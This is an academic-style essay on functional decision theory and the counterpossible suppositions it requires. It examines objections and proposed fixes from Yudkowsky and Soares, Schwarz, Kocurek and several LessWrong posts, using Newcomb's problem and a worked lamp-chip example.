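Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on counterpossibles in almost every choice. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that agents treat their decisions as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose whichever output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if the function she is computing returned "take one box", rather than what would happen if she took only one box.

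In the notation of Gibbard and Harper's formula, the expected utility of an act a is

U(a) = Σ P(f(x) = a □→ s) V(a, s)

where f is the agent's decision function and x is its input, which includes her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed. The formula for CDT has "a" where this one has "f(x) = a".

### Two calculators and a letter about termites

The change matters when something besides the agent's own body depends on f. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both display 7336. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent also computes her function. So when she supposes that the function returns "take one box", she also supposes that the predictor foresaw this. Taking one box is then the better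 choice, as it is under EDT.

FDT differs from EDT when an act is evidence of something that doesn't compute the agent's function. In another of their examples, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, and explains that it sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites, so under EDT she should pay. But termites don't compute her function, so an FDT agent holds the chance of termites fixed. If that chance is p, the output "pay" costs her $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average and the output "refuse" costs her $1,000,000p, so under FDT she should refuse.

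The example also shows that "f(x) = a" and "the agent does a" are different suppositions. If the house has termites and the function returns "pay" when given the letter, the predictor never sends the letter, so she doesn't pay. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this point about a similar blackmail case and recommends that supporters of FDT stop presenting it as a theory about what would happen if the agent performed the act.

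### One input, one output

A function can return only one output for a given input. If f(x) is "take one box", there is no possible world where f returns "take both boxes" for x, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. So an agent who considers an output that f doesn't return is supposing something impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) also say there is no full theory of these suppositions yet. They add that FDT needs an account of when two functions are similar, because a predictor with an imperfect model of the agent computes a slightly different function from the agent's.

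Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and people are fairly good at thinking about how others will predict them. But a mathematician exploring a conjecture usually wants to find out whether it is true, whereas an FDT agent who already knew her function's output would still need to know what would have happened if that output had been different.

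### A program that presses the switch

Suppose a chip controls the lamp. Its program takes v, the value of light, and q, the probability that the breaker is faulty. The program calculates (1 − q)v − 1, the expected utility of pressing the switch. It returns "press" if the result is greater than 0 and "leave" otherwise. A motor presses the switch whenever the chip returns "press". Today v is 10 and q is 0.95, so the expected utility of pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, and the chip returns "leave".

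If q had been 0.3, the result would have been 6 and the chip would have returned "press". This is an ordinary counterfactual, and it is true because the chip is disposed to return "press" when it receives 10 and 0.3. The chip has this disposition even if it never receives those inputs, and an engineer could confirm this by testing an identical chip. Likewise, the motor's disposition makes it true that the switch would have gone down if the motor had received a "press" signal.

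Now suppose that last night the electricity company ran a copy of the program on today's inputs. The company pays the owner 20 if its copy returns "press" and nothing otherwise. The copy returned "leave", so the company paid nothing. What the owner would have gained if the program had returned "press" for the same inputs depends on what we suppose was different.

| What we suppose | Possible? | Company's copy returns | Value to the owner |
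|---|---|---|---|
| An electrical fault turned the chip's "leave" into "press" | Yes | "leave" | −0.5 |
| Someone loaded another program into the chip this morning | Yes | "leave" | −0.5 |
| The programmer wrote another program before the company copied it | Yes | "press" | 19.5 |
| The same function returned "press" for the same inputs | No | "press", according to FDT | 19.5 |

Dispositions settle the first three cases. The company's computer is disposed to run whatever program the company copies onto it, even though nothing that happens to the chip this morning can affect what that computer did last night.

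Each computer is disposed to return the function's value for whatever inputs it receives. We can infer from this disposition how the computers would respond to different inputs, but not what they would do in the impossible case where the function had another value for the same inputs. If Vetter is right that nothing has a disposition with an impossible stimulus, we couldn't infer this from any other disposition of the computers either.

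FDT needs the fourth supposition even though the third is possible and gives the same value here. Suppose the company never copied the program, and one of its own engineers happened to write an identical one without knowing about the chip. If the chip's programmer had written something else, the company's computer would still have returned "leave". Under FDT, the agent still supposes that both outputs change, because both computers run the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares intend this result. They imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, and suggest that the explanation for the calculators' agreement need not be causal.

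### Which algorithm is "my algorithm"?

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT usually doesn't need counterpossibles. "The program in the chip could have returned 'press' today" has two readings. On the *de re* reading, it is about the particular function the chip actually runs, and it is false. On the *de dicto* reading, it is about whichever program the chip has, and it is true, because the chip could have had another program. An agent can similarly suppose that her algorithm, whichever it is, returns a certain act.

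The *de dicto* reading suits most people better because few of us know which function we compute when we make decisions, and this reading takes that uncertainty into account, as we need to. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist himself, but he thinks this version gives the advice FDT's supporters want in the standard cases, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar version, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled her actual function, d, so to keep the forecast accurate she would have to suppose that the model of d behaves like the other function, which is also impossible. This objection fails if the predictor examined the agent, because if she had had a different algorithm, the predictor would have modelled that one. It succeeds when another computer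 runs d for reasons unconnected with the agent, like the computer whose engineer wrote the chip's program independently.

The two readings can lead to different decisions. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, who knows they would make him miserable but would rather live miserably than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to him, a life with them 4, and never existing 0, and there is an 80 per cent chance that his father's choice depended on FDT. If FDT returned "no children", there is an 80 per cent chance that he would never have been born, so that output is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. "Have children" is worth 4, so he should have them. But if he supposes only that his own algorithm returns "no children", his father's choice stays the same, and having no children is worth 10.

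Schwarz offers this as an objection to FDT, and the *de dicto* reading avoids it. But on that reading, an agent may no longer have a reason to cooperate with an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma. If her algorithm could have been different while the copy's stayed the same, she does better by defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with such a case, and want her to cooperate.

### An agent who knows her source code

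An agent who holds her own algorithm fixed, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, still has to reason with counterpossibles. Let δ be the function she actually computes. She meets the condition if she remains certain that δ is her algorithm both when she supposes that her algorithm, whichever it is, returns a, and when she supposes that δ returns a. Given a few modest assumptions, the two readings are then equivalent. If δ doesn't in fact return a, she is supposing something impossible on either reading.

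Kocurek thinks few people meet this condition. Possible exceptions are someone who has learned their algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, and a decision theorist who is sure they will follow a particular theory whatever it recommends. Artificial agents with access to their own source code are more likely candidates, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start.

But an artificial agent needs a reason to hold its code fixed besides having read it. The lamp's owner can be certain that the switch is up and still suppose that it is down. Likewise, an agent can be certain of her code and still think that it would have been different if she had acted differently. She should think this if every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, as Nolan tentatively suggested, but Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with Nolan's suggestion.

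### Can probabilities survive an impossible supposition?

Suppose the agent does hold her function fixed. Schwarz points out that mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, and that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. He says FDT is doomed if its suppositions work like this. If the lamp's function returned "press" today, the company would pay, and it would also not pay. Both counterfactuals would have a probability of 1, so the formula would add 19.5 to −0.5 and give pressing a meaningless utility of 19. Vetter's rule COUNT doesn't help, because it makes both counterfactuals false and so gives pressing a utility of 0.

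*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, speculates that this problem could be useful. If we suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't, we can prove anything, including that 0 = 1, which we can't do if we suppose its actual recommendation. So perhaps an agent could identify that recommendation by discarding every supposition that "contaminates" the world with contradictions. The post concedes that FDT doesn't yet have an axiomatic system in which to carry out such proofs, and that failing to prove a system consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. A more basic problem is that FDT is supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing outputs, but this method discards all the outputs but one without evaluating them.

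Impossible worlds like Nolan's would let the agent accept some counterpossibles and reject others. But Schwarz doubts that her degrees of belief would still be probabilities. Someone who supposes that the lamp's function returns "press" today presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic. She is then certain that −0.5 isn't greater than 0, and so that the function returns "leave". But she is also certain, by supposition, that it returns "press", so her probabilities for two incompatible outputs add up to 2. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they defend FDT partly with a theorem of James Joyce's, which assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

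Kocurek replies that the worry rests on confusing two uses of logical words. Some logicians, called intuitionists, don't accept that every statement is either true or false. A theorist can describe an intuitionist's beliefs using "not" in its classical sense, even though the intuitionist uses the word differently. The rules of probability are part of the theorist's description, so they have to hold only for the theorist's "not". Suppose an agent imagines that A and not-A are both true. The probability of "A and not-A" is then 1 in her sense of "and" and "not", but it is still 0 in the theorist's sense, so her degrees of belief can obey the rules.

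Shifts of meaning can also replace impossible worlds. On Kocurek's account, an agent evaluates a counterpossible by looking for a different interpretation of her words and a possible world that together make the antecedent true. She then checks whether they also make the consequent true. He and Ethan Jerzak have shown that this approach produces the same logic as impossible worlds for a simple language of counterfactuals, but that the logics differ for richer languages.

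This answers the objection about coherence, but not yet the lamp owner's question of whether the company would have paid. We can make "the function returns 'press' today" true by letting "the function" mean a different function and leaving the world as it is. Both computers then still return "leave", and the company pays nothing. We can also make it true by choosing a world where both computers run the different function, and there the company pays. FDT needs this second option. Kocurek allows that context decides which interpretations are reasonable, and accepts that this leaves part of the problem unsolved.

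### Graphs with mathematical nodes

Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's causal graphs instead. They add a variable for the output of the agent's function, with arrows leading to her act and to anything else that computes the same function. CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT on the function's output. In the lamp case, let M be the function's value for today's inputs. M determines what both the chip and the company's computer return. If we set M to "press", the company pays and the owner gains 19.5. If we set only the chip's output to "press", the company doesn't pay and the owner loses 0.5.

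The calculation involves no contradiction, because an intervention removes the equation that normally determines the variable. But the calculation relies on the arrow from M to the company's computer. An engineer can test a causal arrow from a switch to a lamp by pressing the switch and watching the lamp, but nobody can change a function's value for a given input and watch what a computer does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for dependence on mathematics. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. If the arrow just means that the computer's output would have been different had M been different, it restates the counterpossible it was supposed to help evaluate.

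The graph must also specify which other mathematical facts change with M. Schwarz asks whether we can hold fixed what FDT returns for other decision problems. Suppose the company also ran the lamp's program with v at 10 and q at 0.92, and fines the owner 30 if it returned "press". Pressing would be worth −0.2 for those inputs, so the program returned "leave" again. Suppose it had returned "press" for today's inputs. If only that output changes, the owner avoids the fine and gains 19.5. If the program instead returns "press" whenever the result is above −0.6, the earlier output changes too, and the owner pays the fine and loses 10.5. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0, so the owner should want the program to return "press" in the first case and "leave" in the second.

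*Contaminated Worlds Theory* points out the same ambiguity in "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". The statement could be true because addition has an exception for these two numbers, because "+" stands for another operation, or because "1048" names another number. If we change none of these, subtracting 6288 and then 1048 from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0.

Kocurek doubts that any single graph, or any single ranking of impossible worlds, will suit every case. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or rankings lead to the most utility in typical situations. An agent could learn a useful graph this way, but success in typical situations wouldn't show that the graph's arrows were correct in a new situation.

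### Changing the code instead of the mathematics

We could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that the computers run a different function. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a post on LessWrong, suggests replacing f with a function f′ that returns the output in question and otherwise resembles f. We make the replacement in every process that depends on f. For the chip and the program that the company's engineer wrote independently, the antecedent becomes "if both computers had run f′". This is possible, and the computers' dispositions determine that both would then return "press" and the company would pay.

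So dispositions can ground a counterfactual with the consequent that FDT requires. But they don't explain why someone choosing for one computer should suppose that both change. The post also leaves open how closely f′ must resemble f, which was the difficulty with the fine.

A related proposal is that an agent's code depends on what the agent does. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Code A can't return Y given what the robot observed, so the robot would have had different code, B, and would have found B when it looked. This scenario is possible, but it involves backtracking, since the robot's programmers would have had to write different code.

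The proposal can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a program has learned from experience that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. A program that turns right after the same experience would be unusual, and is perhaps most likely to exist in a world where turning right sometimes yields 100. If the program evaluates turning right by what happens in that world, it will turn right and get 5. The person afraid of heights made the same mistake by supposing that they wouldn't have been afraid if they had walked to the cliff edge. A defender can reply that it is even stranger to suppose that the same program, built to get the highest payoff, turns right with nothing else changed.

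*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also proposes erasing information until several consistent possibilities remain. If we forget how the lamp's program calculates and remember only that both computers run it, they might both return "press" or both return "leave", so we compare 19.5 with 0. But if we forget that they run the same program and remember that the company's computer returned "leave", we compare −0.5 with 0 and reach the opposite conclusion. The comparison depends on what we choose to remember, so these counterfactuals resemble those Vetter reads as claims about evidence.

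The most radical alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. An agent who doesn't yet know what she will do can use material conditionals instead, as Bonanno recommends. This is risky for a program that reasons by searching for proofs. Suppose it proves that it will return "leave". It can then prove "if I return 'press', I will lose 100", because the antecedent is false. This gives it a reason to return "leave", which makes the first proof correct, even if pressing would have been worth 19.5. Programmers can prevent this by adding a rule that if the program proves what it will return, it must return something else. As long as the program proves only truths, it will then never find such a proof. But an engineer who later knows that the program returned "leave" can't use material conditionals to say whether it chose well, because every conditional that begins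 "if it returned 'press'" is true.

### Does anything have to make it true?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper. On their view, these scenarios are tools for making decisions, not worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind, so FDT doesn't require any particular metaphysics. They also argue that CDT is no better off under determinism, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can return only one output. The parallel is imperfect, because a world where Suzie raises her hand is possible as long as the past or the laws could have been different, even if the actual past and laws guarantee that she lowers it. Changing the past or the laws wouldn't let a function return a different output for the same input.

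*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that FDT can't remain neutral. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor is already blackmailing someone who has never thought about blackmail before. It would have been good to be disposed to refuse, but that doesn't obviously give the victim a reason to refuse now. The post describes three ways to supply one:

- Other branches of reality exist, and refusing prevents the blackmail there.
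- Refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- The agent might be an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world.

The first resembles Lewis's concrete worlds, but FDT also needs impossible worlds. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, who proposed an earlier theory of this kind, says it seems to make no sense to think that impossible worlds all exist. The third is the most promising for two computers with no common cause, since one abstract function could explain why both return "leave". That alone would not explain what they would have returned if the function had been different.

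*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no fact about which decision theory is best, because "what would happen if the agent chose differently?" can mean several different questions. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, taking both boxes would pay more. If the miracle came earlier, when someone specified her programming, the predictor would have foreseen its effects, and taking one box would pay more. A realist can accept both answers, as we can for the faulty chip and the programmer who wrote different code. The realist can still ask which question an agent should use to decide.

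Perhaps people ask for a single answer because they still hold an older picture of choice, in which several acts are really open. If only one act was ever going to happen, they have to find something else to compare. They want the options to share a past, for a fair comparison, and they want the predictor to be as reliable under each option as the story says. When the predictor is perfect, Newcomb's problem doesn't allow both, so CDT keeps the shared past and FDT keeps the reliable predictor.

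A counterfactual can have a truthmaker even if counterfactual reasoning can only be justified circularly. One might also suspect that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already reasons with them. To justify a way of evaluating them, we ask which method would work best in different circumstances, which is itself a counterfactual question. The case for FDT has this form, since Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it for the utility that agents would get by following it. Even so, a weak spring in the breaker can make it true that the lamp would have stayed dark. It is much harder to find a truthmaker for a counterfactual in which a function returns a different output for the same input.
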